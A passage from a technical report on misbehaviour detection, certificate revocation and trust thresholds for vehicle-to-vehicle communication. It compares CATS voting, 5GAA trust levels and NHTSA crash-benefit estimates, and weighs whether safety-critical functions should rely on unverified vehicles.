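The truck sends its report only when it has a suitable connection, such as a mobile network, a roadside unit, a charging station, the owner's Wi-Fi or a workshop's diagnostic equipment. The delay could be seconds, or months if the truck waits for its next service. If its storage fills up, the truck may delete old reports it has not yet sent.

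ETSI published this version of the standard in January 2026, but according to that version, Europe's certificate policy still leaves reporting requirements to a future release. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium had called for such rules in 2021 so that systems under different root authorities would work together.

### Investigation

The consortium also describes SCA's procedure for investigating reports. The misbehaviour authority collects all reports about the same vehicle, reconstructs the events and decides whether the vehicle is honest, faulty or malicious. If the vehicle is faulty, the misbehaviour authority asks for it to be suspended while the enrolment authority and the manufacturer look into the cause. If it is malicious, the misbehaviour authority asks the enrolment authority to revoke its long-term credential.

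There seem to be no published figures on how long such an investigation takes. Much of the work may be clearing honest vehicles, since most reports would be about them at the rates in the example.

### Revocation in Europe and the United States

European systems mainly exclude a vehicle by refusing it new certificates. The enrolment authority puts the vehicle on an internal block list and stops confirming its applications, and the certificates already in the car expire. European pseudonym certificates are valid for seven days, so the front car could keep sending accepted messages for up to a week after the decision. If it has stored certificates for the next four weeks, exclusion could take up to five weeks. Other cars are not notified of the decision and just stop getting messages with valid certificates from that car.

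The American system uses revocation lists to identify the certificates that other vehicles should reject. The roles in 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) include a misbehaviour authority, a signer for the lists and a distribution centre.

A car may hold more than 1,000 certificates for one year, so listing each one would make revocation lists very long. Instead, linkage authorities derive an identifier in each certificate from secret seeds. To revoke a car, the authority publishes the car's seeds for the current period, and every receiver can then calculate the identifiers in its remaining certificates. The calculation works only forwards in time, so nobody can use the published seeds to trace the car's earlier journeys.

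A receiver continues to accept the misbehaving car's certificates until it gets the new revocation list. It can then reject the car, even if those certificates would have stayed valid for months. The delay is longest for receiving cars that rarely have a connection.

Europe cannot easily adopt such lists for pseudonym certificates. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium noted in 2021 that ETSI's security standards did not support them and that cars already on the road could not process them. One proposed alternative, O-Token, broadcasts an order for the misbehaving vehicle's security module to delete all its certificates. This could be much faster than waiting for the certificates to expire, but the order has to reach the module in a vehicle that an attacker may control.

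### CATS: votes from other vehicles

A compromised vehicle can do a lot of damage in a week. Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *CATS*, propose a faster system for shared perception that combines a long-term reputation with votes from other vehicles. It needs no roadside units, but it assumes that every car has an internet connection. It works like this:

1. A car compares the data it receives with its own sensors. It votes for the sender if the two agree and against it if they conflict. If it has no view of the object, it does not vote.
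2. The car sends its vote to a central authority together with the sender's latest signed beacon, a short message that contains the sender's certificate. The beacon is evidence that the voter was within radio range.
3. The authority keeps a score for each vehicle. With the recommended setting, votes from two others are enough to change a vehicle's status from trusted to untrusted. Other cars still check an untrusted vehicle's data but do not use it for driving, and the vehicle may not vote.
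4. The authority also divides time into windows of 20 seconds. A vehicle gets a yellow flag in the first window with a vote against it. If another vote against it arrives in a later window, it gets a red flag, and the authority bans it and revokes its certificates.
5. Each pseudonym certificate states whether the vehicle is trusted. When the status changes, the authority revokes the old certificates and issues new ones, unless it has banned the vehicle. Receivers therefore don't have to ask the authority about every sender, though they still have to learn which certificates it has revoked.

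Receivers also compare data from several trusted vehicles and reject any that conflicts with the majority. This requires at least three vehicles that can see the same object.

Asavisanu and colleagues simulated rush hours in Berlin and Boston, with more than 27,000 vehicles on the road at a time and between 0.2 and 20 percent of them misbehaving. On average, the authority banned a misbehaving vehicle in less than 58 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 800 metres in that time. In one example, another car noticed a sensor failure after two seconds, and the authority banned the faulty vehicle 39 seconds after the failure. In another, an attacker stopped attacking and regained some of its score, but kept its yellow flag. When it attacked again about a minute later, the authority banned it as soon as another car detected the attack.

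On average, CATS let through 230 times fewer bad messages than the next best system, but it blocked about 4.2 times as many good ones. The untrusted status was important for blocking bad messages. In a Boston test with 5 percent of vehicles misbehaving, 0.05 percent of bad messages got through, compared with 0.60 percent when vehicles could only be trusted or banned. Both versions lost about 0.68 percent of good messages.

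These simulations assumed that every vehicle had the equipment and that no messages were lost or delayed. Europe has so few equipped cars today that a misbehaving vehicle might go a long time without meeting enough voters.

Asavisanu and colleagues also calculated the risk from faulty equipment. They assume that 10 percent of lidars fail within ten years and that a faulty one stays trusted for 250 seconds. The probability that a lidar is faulty but still trusted at a given moment is then

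0.1 × 250 seconds/10 years ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁸.

Adding other faults raises this to about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. On that basis, they recommend using shared data even from a single trusted neighbour, which cars could do 99.99 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent if they required two neighbours. The estimate leaves out malicious vehicles, so it doesn't show that one neighbour is enough when somebody may be attacking.

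### False accusations

Attackers can also use votes to remove honest vehicles. Under CATS, two compromised vehicles can get an honest one banned for a week by voting against it in different windows. Afterwards, neither can vote against any vehicle for a period much longer than the ban, and repeated accusations against the same vehicle extend this period. In a longer simulation, between 5 and 50 percent of vehicles worked together to ban as many honest ones as possible. The honest vehicles returned to service faster than the attackers could ban them.

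Attackers can also vote for one another to keep up their scores, but a vehicle can vote for the same vehicle only about once a week, and favourable votes do not remove a flag. Asavisanu and colleagues conclude that attackers would need more vehicles than there are honest ones in the area to protect a single attacker for 20 seconds.

These limits also restrict honest voters, because a car that has voted against one attacker cannot vote against another until the waiting period ends. CATS sets the period so that a misbehaving vehicle should still have a 99 percent chance of meeting a car that can vote against it, but that calculation depends on heavy traffic with many equipped cars.

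The authority in CATS knows each voter's real identity, so a car with several pseudonyms still has only one vote. This prevents Sybil attacks on the voting, but the authority could also work out who met whom. ETSI's rules avoid this by keeping long-term identities from the misbehaviour authority.

Even honest voters can get a vehicle banned by mistake. If they made errors as often as the detector in the earlier example, and one sender in 1,000 were malicious, about half of the vehicles with two independent votes against them would be honest.

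### Regaining trust

A vehicle can lose trust through false accusations, a detector's mistake or a fault that its owner has since repaired. Under CATS, an untrusted vehicle can regain trust without any action by its owner, because other cars continue to check its data and vote for the vehicle when the data is correct. A yellow flag expires after a period that starts at seven days and gets longer with each ban.

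A banned vehicle has two ways back:

- The owner waits for the ban to end and then declares the vehicle fit for service. It returns as untrusted and has to earn enough votes to become trusted again. Asavisanu and colleagues estimate about a week for this, so full recovery from a first ban takes roughly two weeks. The ban stays on the vehicle's record and makes the next one longer.
- The owner takes the vehicle to an approved station for inspection. If it passes, it becomes fully trusted at once, and the authority clears its record of bans.

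An owner's declaration is weak evidence because the owner may not know that the vehicle is still compromised. An inspection is more reliable if it covers the software as well as the sensors, and remote attestation could provide part of that evidence.

Under the European procedure from SCA, a faulty vehicle is only suspended at first, so it can keep its long-term credential if an investigation clears it. The American policy from 5GAA has separate rules for vehicles that apply for new keys after revocation.

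Under CATS, an honest owner has to wait out the ban or arrange an inspection, even if both accusers were compromised. Neither option involves checking whether the original accusations were true. A report under ETSI's standard contains the original messages, which an authority could re-examine if the owner appealed. But if the accusation depends on the accuser's radar readings, the authority would need evidence from another vehicle to settle the case.

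## Which functions may depend on another vehicle's data

A compromised vehicle can keep sending accepted messages for days before its certificates expire or an authority revokes them. The harm it does in that time depends on how other cars use its messages. A false report that only lights a symbol on the dashboard does little damage, but the same report can cause a crash if it controls the brakes.

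### What makes a function safety-critical

A function is safety-critical if its wrong action or failure to act can directly cause injury. When a function uses data from other vehicles, the risk depends on how severe the injuries could be, how much time people have to react, and whether the car's own sensors can check the data in time.

Carmakers already have a method for rating such risks in ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety. Engineers rate each dangerous fault on three scales. Severity runs from S0 to S3. Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often a vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm. Together these ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A, the lowest, to D, the strictest. If none of the ratings is zero, the level depends on their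 sum: 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A lower sum gives QM, for "quality management", which means the fault needs no special safety measures.

5GAA (2021) applied this method to emergency-brake warnings on a busy, fast road. The receiving car only warns its driver. The main danger is that the driver brakes hard and a following vehicle without a radio hits the car from behind.

| Fault | Exposure | Severity | Controllability | Rating |
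|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sent although nobody is braking hard | E4 | S2–S3 | C3 | C to D |
| Less critical event labelled as emergency braking | E4 | S2 | C2 | B |
| Real warning with the wrong position | E1–E2 | S2–S3 | C3 | QM to B |
| Warning missing or too late | E1–E2 | S2–S3 | C3 | QM to B |

A false warning gets a higher rating than a missing one because of exposure. Drivers spend more than a tenth of their time in fast, dense traffic, where sudden braking is dangerous, but may need a real emergency-brake warning only a few times a year. The low rating for a wrong position assumes that a real emergency triggered the message. A compromised vehicle can send a warning at any time, so its false warnings belong in the first row. 5GAA calculated the rating for the mislabelled event in more detail, but describes the others as indicative and in need of further analysis.

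In *Functional Safety for V2X use cases* (2021), the V2X chip maker Autotalks disagrees with 5GAA and says that a system that only alerts the driver needs no more than QM. The two assessments differ mainly in their assumptions about how drivers behave. 5GAA assumes that drivers come to trust the warnings and brake hard without looking for other evidence, especially if a recorded voice tells them to. A driver who gets a less urgent notice is more likely to look first, so the wording of a warning can change how dangerous a false one is.

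### When the car's own sensors can check in time

A car that detects a stationary queue with its own sensors needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

to stop, where *v* is its speed, *t* the time until the brakes respond and *b* the braking. At 120 km/h, with half a second for *t* and 8 metres per second squared for *b*, this is 86 metres. If the sensors can detect the queue from 100 metres away, the car can stop without any radio message, and an early warning just makes the stop gentler. If a bend hides the queue until the car is 60 metres away, the car depends on the warning. It could avoid this by driving more slowly, because at 98 km/h it can stop within 60 metres. Whether a car depends on received data is therefore partly a matter of the speed and following distance it chooses.

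5GAA's ratings for remote driving, in which an operator in a control centre steers the vehicle over a mobile network, show how much an independent check can matter. Wrong control data is rated QM if the vehicle's own sensors still work and can check it, but ASIL D if they don't. The same reasoning applies when the data comes from another car instead of a control centre.

### Four classes of cooperation

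SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2020), also known as J3216, distinguishes four kinds of cooperation:

- **Class A, status sharing:** a vehicle reports its position and speed, or what it has detected.
- **Class B, intent sharing:** a vehicle reports what it plans to do, such as change lanes.
- **Class C, agreement seeking:** vehicles negotiate a plan, such as who merges first.
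- **Class D, prescriptive:** one party gives an instruction and the other follows it. Automated vehicles do this only in specific situations that their designers have provided for.

Driver warnings, automatic braking and shared perception need only class A. Short-gap following also works mainly with status data, though vehicles may add their planned acceleration. Merging and crossing use class B or C. Platoon leadership involves class C when vehicles agree to join, and comes close to class D if the followers do what the leader tells them.

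The classes describe what vehicles exchange, and a lower class can be more dangerous than a higher one. For example, a class A report of hard braking can make a following vehicle in a platoon brake within a fraction of a second, while a class C negotiation about a lane change leaves the vehicle time to check the gap.

SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a cooperative merge in which roadside infrastructure sends the class D instructions and the vehicles exchange only class A or class C messages with one another. Drivers already follow instructions from road operators, for example at traffic lights, but have no comparable reason to obey a passing car. A cautious rule would therefore not require any vehicle to accept class D instructions from an ordinary vehicle.

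SAE International's April 2025 revision of J3216 says it is not meant to suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. An automated vehicle that can drive safely without cooperation can refuse to cooperate with an unverified vehicle, though it may then have to drive more slowly, wait longer or leave a larger gap.

### Limits for six functions

5GAA's *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions phase 2* (2025) examines several cooperative functions, including group starts at traffic lights, cooperative lane changes, and overtaking with video from the vehicle ahead. For group starts and lane changes, it notes that the trust required depends heavily on whether a vehicle uses its own sensors to confirm what others report. The table applies that idea more widely, and its last column shows which limits come from published work and which are inferred from the evidence.

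| Function | Harm from a false message | Harm from ignoring a true one | Check needed | Still allowed without it | Origin of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver warning | Driver brakes hard and another car hits the back | Driver notices the hazard later | Valid credentials, plausible data, sender ahead in the same or a neighbouring lane | A notice that does not tell the driver to brake | Lane check: 5GAA; milder notice: inferred |
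| Automatic braking | Car brakes hard for no reason | Car brakes later, perhaps too late | Confirmation by own sensors, or a trust opinion that meets a strict required level | A notice; braking on the car's own sensors | Required level and notice: 5GAA; strictness: inferred |
| Short-gap following | Follower brakes needlessly or gets too close | Longer gap, higher fuel use | Software, position and agreement with radar, all before the gap closes | Ordinary adaptive cruise control at its normal gap | Fallback: Garlichs and colleagues; check beforehand: inferred |
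| Seeing behind obstructions | A hidden vehicle is missing from the picture, or a false one appears | No advance view | A second, independent view of the same area | Treating a reported object as a possible hazard, but never treating an area as clear | Inferred |
| Negotiated merging or crossing | Two vehicles enter the same space | A wait or a later merge | Own sensors show that the gap is open or that the other vehicle is yielding | Merging and giving way under normal traffic rules | Right to abort: 5GAA; the rest: inferred |
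| Platoon leadership | All followers receive wrong data | The platoon does not form, or it splits | The checks for short-gap following, plus the leader's braking ability | Last place in the platoon, or driving separately | Last place for suspect vehicles: Lyons and colleagues; for newcomers: inferred |

A car can check other vehicles before it joins a platoon, because joining is optional and the car can keep a normal gap in the meantime. It should finish the checks before closing the gap, since a follower that discovers a problem at a short gap needs several seconds to drop back to a safe distance. A warning from a passing car leaves no time for such checks, so the main protection is to limit what the warning can make the receiving car do.

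*Automatic braking.* The 2021 analysis also describes a system that warns the driver first, then brakes if the driver does not react within a set time and the warning is still valid. How hard the car brakes may depend on how close the following vehicles are and whether they have radios too. Warning the driver first gives them a chance to look for evidence, but it uses some of the time gained by the radio message.

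*Seeing behind obstructions.* In the overtaking function, the vehicle ahead sends video to the driver behind and may also report the position and speed of oncoming traffic. Two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 100 km/h, close at 56 metres per second, so an eight-second overtaking manoeuvre needs about 440 metres of clear road. The driver cannot check the oncoming lane properly before pulling out, so a video that omits a car is very dangerous.

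5GAA stresses that having no information about an area is very different from knowing that it is empty. A report from an unverified vehicle can justify slowing down and looking more carefully, but the lack of one does not justify pulling out. Under this rule, a car may still slow down for a vehicle that does not exist.

The sender's sensors also have to suit the receiver's purpose. In 5GAA's example, one car has a sensor designed for cruise control. It measures objects ahead well but may have blind spots elsewhere. Another car that uses that sensor's data for lane keeping could miss an object in a blind spot, even though the sender is honest and its sensor works as designed.

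In a cooperative lane change, one vehicle announces the manoeuvre, the others reply that they will take part, and the first confirms that it will begin. A compromised vehicle could promise to open a gap and then keep its speed, but the merging car can usually measure the gap before it moves over. At a crossing with poor visibility, though, two cars may approach at speed because each expects the other to yield, and by the time their sensors show otherwise it may be too late to stop.

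IRT SystemX presented an intersection assistant that uses motion data from other vehicles only if the data is considered trusted. A nearby edge computer assesses the senders using evidence and misbehaviour reports, and the car runs its own checks on the data. If data fails the assessment, the car would have to approach the intersection as if no message had arrived.

*Platoon leadership.* In 5GAA's group start, a traffic control centre assigns automated vehicles to a group at a red light, and the lead vehicle tells the others when to go. Each vehicle first declares its abilities, such as how hard it can brake. If a declaration is wrong, the group may have to abandon the manoeuvre, or a vehicle may be unable to respond to emergency braking. If followers control their movements directly from the leader's data, 5GAA calls for a high level of trust in all of that data, including speed, position,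 time and acceleration.

An unverified vehicle that joins the back of a platoon can do much less harm than one that joins farther forward, because no platoon member follows it. It can still run into the vehicle ahead, so it should keep a normal following distance until it has been verified.

### How 5GAA derives the required level

The white paper on dynamic trust defines how much trust automatic braking needs as a required trustworthiness level. This level is the minimum belief and the maximum disbelief and uncertainty that a function may accept. 5GAA uses a risk analysis to calculate one level for the integrity of sensor data and another for the integrity of received V2V messages.

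The minimum belief is

*b** = *β* + (*R* − 1)(1 − *β*)/5,

where *R* is the highest relevant risk rating, from 1 to 5, and *β* is a baseline that the manufacturer chooses. *R* is 3 in both cases. For sensor data, the highest risk is an attacker imitating a sensor, and 5GAA sets the baseline at 0.2. This gives 0.2 + 2 × 0.16 = 0.52. For V2V messages, the highest risk is tampering with the sending vehicle, and the baseline is 0, so the result is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The whole difference comes from the baseline.

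The maximum disbelief depends on the possible damage:

*d** = 1 − (*w*₁*I*₁ + *w*₂*I*₂ + …).

Each *I* is the impact on one area, such as safety or operation, scored 0 if negligible, 0.5 if moderate, 0.75 if major and 1 if severe. The weights *w* add up to one.

| Area | Sensor data: weight × impact | V2V messages: weight × impact |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.5 × 1 | 0.4 × 0 |
| Economic | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0 × 0 |
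| Operation | 0.3 × 0.75 | 0.6 × 0.5 |
| Privacy | 0 × 0 | 0 × 0 |
| Total | 0.825 | 0.3 |
| Maximum disbelief | 0.175 | 0.7 |

The maximum uncertainty allowed for a system depends on how rigorously engineers must develop and test it (its required assurance) and how well it can detect an incident. 5GAA rates both, uses the ratings to set an acceptance level from 1 to 5, and divides that level by five to get the limit. The sensor system needs high assurance and cannot detect an attack, so its level is 2 and its limit is 0.4. The V2V system needs moderate assurance and can compare messages with data from the car's own sensors, so its level is 3 and its limit is 0.6.

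The required levels are therefore (0.52, 0.175, 0.4) for sensor data and (0.4, 0.7, 0.6) for V2V messages. 5GAA presents the formulas as illustrations and expects manufacturers to adapt them.

### Why the limits for V2V messages are so lax

5GAA says the values are laxer because the driver assistance system relies mainly on its own sensors. On that assumption, a false message can do little damage, and the calculation gives a false location a safety impact of zero.

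The white paper's risk analysis also links altered V2V messages to a second kind of damage, in which manipulated data makes the system malfunction, and rates it as severe. 5GAA recommends using the worst relevant case but leaves this one out when calculating the V2V disbelief limit. Including it, with the same weights and the impacts from the sensor calculation, gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85. The maximum disbelief would then be 0.15 instead of 0.7.

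The V2V limits of 0.7 on disbelief and 0.6 on uncertainty also have no effect. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to one, so an opinion that meets the third limit, a belief of at least 0.4, has at most 0.6 left for the other two. The V2V level therefore requires only a belief of at least 0.4. An opinion of (0.4, 0.6, 0) passes, although it contains more disbelief than belief.

### The five scenarios and the unknown vehicle

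In 5GAA's five scenarios, car A evaluates position data from car B. The next table compares the trust opinions in these scenarios with both required levels, first as published and then as recalculated earlier with consistent discounting and fusion. It also includes the vehicle for which car A's only information is the vehicle's own claim that its sensor is reliable.

| Case | Published opinion | Meets sensor level | Meets V2V level | Recalculated opinion | Meets sensor level | Meets V2V level |
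|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.66, 0.11, 0.23) | Yes | Yes | (0.67, 0.11, 0.22) | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | (0.77, 0, 0.22) | Yes | Yes | (0.78, 0, 0.22) | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | (0.43, 0.2, 0.37) | No | Yes | (0.56, 0.22, 0.22) | No | Yes |
| 4 | (0.33, 0.3, 0.37) | No | No | (0.44, 0.33, 0.22) | No | Yes |
| 5 | (0.2, 0.265, 0.535) | No | No | (0.5, 0.17, 0.33) | No | Yes |
| Unknown vehicle | – | – | – | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | No | Yes |

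5GAA itself compares the scenarios only with the sensor level, which it derived from risks to the receiving car's own sensors but applies to a position sent by another car. The V2V level was meant for received messages, but with the recalculated opinions every case meets it, including scenario 4, in which all three checks of the sensor data have failed.

The unknown vehicle fails the sensor level because its belief is 0.02 too low and its uncertainty 0.1 too high. It passes the V2V level only because of what it claims about itself. Without that claim, the opinion of it would be (0, 0, 1), which fails both levels. A disbelief limit of 0.15 would exclude scenarios 3, 4 and 5 but not the unknown vehicle, because there is no evidence against it. To exclude it, a manufacturer has to require more belief, allow less uncertainty, or ignore what a vehicle claims about itself.

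Acting on a message because an unknown vehicle passes the V2V level does little harm if the car's own sensors can overrule the message in time. The level's lax values are based on the assumption that they can. That assumption fails when only the unknown vehicle can see the hazard, so passing the level would be a poor reason to brake hard.

A stricter level for that case can be estimated from the 2021 ratings for false warnings. This is an illustration: the white paper applies its method to safety ratings only for missing messages, and calls that use experimental. Its conversion tables, with a baseline of 0 and moderate detection, give:

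| Rating of a false warning | Required level | Which scenarios pass |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL C | (0.6, 0.25, 0.6) | 1 and 2 |
| ASIL D | (0.8, 0, 0.4) | None |

Even scenario 2, in which every check succeeds, falls about 0.02 short of the belief of 0.8 required for ASIL D. One more positive result would be enough to reach it, however trivial the check, because the formula counts all evidence equally. Four of the seven pieces of supporting evidence in scenario 2 also come from car B's claim about its own sensor. A stricter limit therefore helps only if the evidence is good.

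The minimum belief can also become outdated, because it depends partly on how difficult an attack is, and attacks may become easier during a car's life. If the risk rating rose from 3 to 4, the minimum would increase from 0.4 to 0.6 for V2V messages and from 0.52 to 0.68 for sensor data. Scenario 1 would then fail to meet the minimum for sensor data. A manufacturer would need to repeat the risk analysis from time to time and update the minimums in cars already on the road.

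### Graded braking

With the simplest rule, the car brakes automatically if the data meets the required level. Otherwise, it ignores the data or shows the driver a notice. 5GAA also suggests a graded response:

| Scenario | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| 1 | Full braking, up to 8 m/s² |
| 2 | Half braking, up to 4 m/s², while the car's own sensors check the data |
| 3 | Quarter braking, up to 2 m/s² |
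| 4 | A notice to the driver |
| 5 | No use of the data |

The white paper appears to have swapped scenarios 1 and 2. It describes scenario 1 as having the most trustworthy data, but scenario 2 has more belief and no negative evidence. Full braking should presumably go with scenario 2 and half braking with scenario 1.

Scenario 3 fails the required level but still gets quarter braking because it is close to the limit, which makes the limit less strict than it looks. The unknown vehicle is about as close, so a rule based on distance from the limit could let it slow the car at 2 metres per second squared. With the recalculated opinions, scenario 5 would be even closer, although the only check on car B has failed.

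Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h receives a warning and brakes for one second, until its own sensors can confirm or refute it. If the warning is true, the car then brakes fully. If it is false, the car stops braking and holds its reduced speed, while the driver behind reacts two seconds after the braking began.

| Initial braking | True warning: car stops earlier by | False warning: speed lost | False warning: car behind gets closer by |
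|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 9 metres | 7 km/h | 3 metres |
| Half | 18 metres | 14 km/h | 6 metres |
| Full | 33 metres | 29 km/h | 12 metres |

The benefit and the disruption to traffic behind grow at about the same rate, but the risk of a crash does not. If the car behind follows at only 10 metres, it has enough room in the first two cases but hits the braking car in the third. Gentle braking therefore gains some useful distance, and the traffic behind can usually adjust to it. This assumes that the sensors can confirm or rule out the hazard within a second. If a truck blocks the view for longer, the car has to decide whether to keep slowing down for a hazard that nothing else confirms.

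It would also be sensible to limit the total speed a car can lose by braking in response to unconfirmed messages. This total matters as much as the braking force, because a compromised vehicle could repeat its warning every time the car recovers. The limit is an inference and does not appear in 5GAA's proposal.

### What the standards cover

Safety standards developed for single vehicles do not fit cooperative functions well. *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture* (Kochanthara, Rood and colleagues, 2021) points out that ISO 26262 was designed for one vehicle at a time. When cars brake automatically on V2V data, a fault in one manufacturer's car can trigger the brakes in another's, and neither company controls the whole system.

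5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (February 2025) reported that nobody had thoroughly investigated the trust requirements for such functions or defined a standard way to share the evidence. It proposes that type-approval authorities, which certify new vehicle models, also issue certificates about a vehicle's sensors and computers. A vehicle would send these certificates at the start of a cooperative manoeuvre. It would report information that changes more quickly, such as a sensor fault, in its regular messages, or stop sending the affected data. Like other fixed evidence, the certificates would not show whether the software is still intact.

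ETSI has been preparing a technical report, TR 103 917, on the use of V2X messages in functions that act automatically. It covers hazards caused by faults (ISO 26262) and hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate (ISO 21448). According to 5GAA's September 2025 white paper, ETSI planned a stable draft for January 2026. The report is a preliminary study to collect use cases, requirements and gaps for later standards, so it would not itself set limits for carmakers.

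J3216 does not set such limits either, because it is an information report that defines terms. UN Regulation 131 defines an emergency braking system for trucks and buses as one that automatically detects an imminent forward collision and brakes. The definition, as 5GAA quotes it, does not specify whether the vehicle's own sensors must detect the collision.

5GAA wants standards to specify how to convert risk ratings into numbers, weight the different kinds of damage and choose the baseline, though type-approval rules could also set the baseline. With a risk rating of 3 and all else equal, a car with a baseline of 0 accepts a belief of 0.5, while a car with a baseline of 0.2 rejects it. The same warning from an unknown vehicle could therefore make one car brake and not the other.

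## The argument for excluding unverified vehicles and the objections to it

Carmakers could remove such differences by agreeing that no safety-critical function may depend on an unverified vehicle. The argument for this rule has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A valid signature shows that an authorised vehicle sent a message, but not that the message is true.
2. Most vehicles that meet are strangers, and they part before either can build up a record of the other.
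3. In a safety-critical function, a false message can injure people before anyone detects it.
4. The receiving car's own sensors often cannot check the message in time.
5. Safety-critical functions should therefore not depend on unverified vehicles.

### Who holds this view

Veselsky and colleagues give the strictest version of the rule, that "safety-critical decisions cannot be made based on data shared from untrusted sources". But they accept a vehicle as trusted once it has shown that it is nearby, so their rule is more lenient than it sounds. Garlichs and colleagues hold that only accurate data may reach a platoon follower's cruise control, and that the follower must ultimately trust its own sensors. Their follower still cooperates with a stranger for as long as the stranger's messages match its behaviour.

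5GAA also starts from the zero-trust model, in which no device counts as trustworthy by default. It advises manufacturers against setting the minimum belief at zero, because that might breach the model. But its graded braking still gives partly trusted data a limited effect. Raya and colleagues would base a decision on several pieces of evidence and "very rarely if at all" on a single report, whoever sent it.

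The American road safety agency, NHTSA, did not want to exclude strangers. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017) proposed to require V2V in all new light vehicles. NHTSA expected cars to warn their drivers based on signed messages from any equipped vehicle, while a reporting system identified misbehaving vehicles so that others could block them.

### What a signature is worth

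NHTSA expected signatures to establish the sender's credentials and to give receivers confidence that a message came from a certified device in good working condition. Each device would protect its keys in hardened hardware and check its own hardware and software for tampering. If all of this worked, a valid signature would make it considerably more likely that a message was true.

Even with certification and tampering checks, a signature would not prove that a message is true. Certification describes a device at the time of the test, and tampering checks can miss an attack. Raya and colleagues also point out that an attacker may control the inputs of a vehicle whose software nobody has altered, and the vehicle then signs a false report. The Volkswagen that reported 580 km/h probably did so without an attacker. The first premise therefore holds, but a signature is some evidence of truth.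 The strength of that evidence depends on what the authorities check before they issue certificates.

### Why most vehicles are strangers

Garlichs and colleagues reject trust systems that rely on repeated meetings because two vehicles are rarely close together on the same road and moving at a similar speed, even on a route that people drive regularly. The second premise is therefore sound for a warning from a passing car, but weaker for platoons, whose members stay together long enough to test one another.

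One reply is that a receiver doesn't need a record of the sender if it can judge the report's content. That works on a busy road where several equipped cars can see the same hazard. But if only one car in a hundred is equipped, the receiver often has just one report and no others to compare it with.

A more serious objection to the conclusion is that if nearly every vehicle is a stranger, a car that ignores strangers discards nearly every message it receives. Garlichs and colleagues note that a fixed group of known vehicles may suit a logistics company, but that platooning saves the most fuel and road space when any suitable vehicle can join.

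The rule could also discourage people from buying the equipment. NHTSA described V2V as a network technology, in which each buyer's benefit depends on how many other people have bought it. The owner of a car that ignores unverified vehicles gets no benefit from their radios.

### How many crashes V2V could prevent

Ignoring a true warning can also kill people. NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016), which accompanied the proposal, estimated how many crashes two driver warnings could prevent. Intersection Movement Assist warns of a vehicle approaching from the side at a junction. Left Turn Assist warns a driver who is about to turn left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. If every light vehicle in the United States had both, the yearly figures would be:

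| | Intersection Movement Assist | Left Turn Assist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant crashes | 770,747 | 291,651 | 1,062,398 |
| Share prevented | 43–56% | 37–63% | – |
| Crashes prevented | 331,000–432,000 | 108,000–184,000 | 439,000–615,000 |
| Deaths in relevant crashes | 1,824 | 548 | 2,372 |
| Lives saved | 784–1,021 | 203–345 | 987–1,366 |

The total is 13 to 18 percent of all crashes between light vehicles. The shares come from simulations of crashes with and without the warnings, not from traffic data. The lower figure for Intersection Movement Assist assumes that the warning stays off when both vehicles are travelling below 25 mph.

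These estimates assume honest senders. For a fleet in which only some vehicles have the equipment, NHTSA also uses a communication rate, the probability that the vehicles in a crash can exchange messages and give a warning. The rate depends only on how many vehicles have radios and warning software, and does not account for senders whose messages are false or receivers that reject true ones. At full adoption the rate is 1, so the totals are the number of crashes multiplied by the share that the warnings prevent.

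The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the benefits lost under a strict rule. If only one pair of cars in ten had verified each other before reaching the junction, and cars ignored all unverified cars, the warnings would prevent 44,000 to 62,000 crashes a year. The value of the prevented crashes would fall from $54.7 to $74 billion down to $5.5 to $7.4 billion. NHTSA expected V2V to cost $3.8 to $4.7 billion a year by 2060, so the benefits would only slightly exceed the cost. One in ten is only an illustration, since the true share would depend on how quickly cars can verify each other.

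In 2014, the U.S. Department of Transportation estimated that the same two warnings could prevent up to 592,000 crashes and save up to 1,083 lives, which is close to the later analysis. Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, gave a far larger figure, saying that V2V could eliminate or soften 80 percent of light-vehicle crashes that don't involve impaired drivers, according to WardsAuto. His figure includes crashes that would still happen but do less harm, and it isn't limited to the two warnings.

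These benefits also depend on most cars having the equipment. NHTSA expected 56 percent of cars to have radios and 34 percent to have warnings in 2030. At those levels, the two warnings would prevent only 107,000 to 148,000 crashes. NHTSA (2023) withdrew the proposal behind that forecast in November 2023, after a newer V2V protocol arrived and the communications regulator issued its decision on the radio band.

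### When the car's own sensors cannot help

NHTSA chose these two warnings because it believed only V2V could make them work effectively. Its estimate therefore covers only crashes where the car's own sensors are of little use. Radio reaches around corners and past other vehicles, and NHTSA put its range at nearly twice that of some sensors.

This supports the fourth premise, but it also increases the harm of excluding unverified vehicles. A car is least able to detect a false message when its view is blocked, which is also when a true message is most useful. Veselsky and colleagues assume a crowded road when they argue that rejecting an honest vehicle does little harm. At a quiet junction where parked cars block the view, there may be no second reporter and nothing for the sensors to detect.

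### When a car should act on a message

Both mistakes have a cost, so a car needs a way to weigh them. Let *p* be the probability that a message is true. Let *C*_false be the extra cost of acting on a false message, and *C*_miss the extra cost of ignoring a true one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *C*_false, and the expected cost of ignoring the message is *p* × *C*_miss. Acting is the better choice if

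*p* > *C*_false/(*C*_false + *C*_miss).

The next table applies this rule to two situations. It uses an average saving of about $120,000 per crash prevented, in 2014 dollars, which is NHTSA's total savings divided by the number of crashes prevented. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

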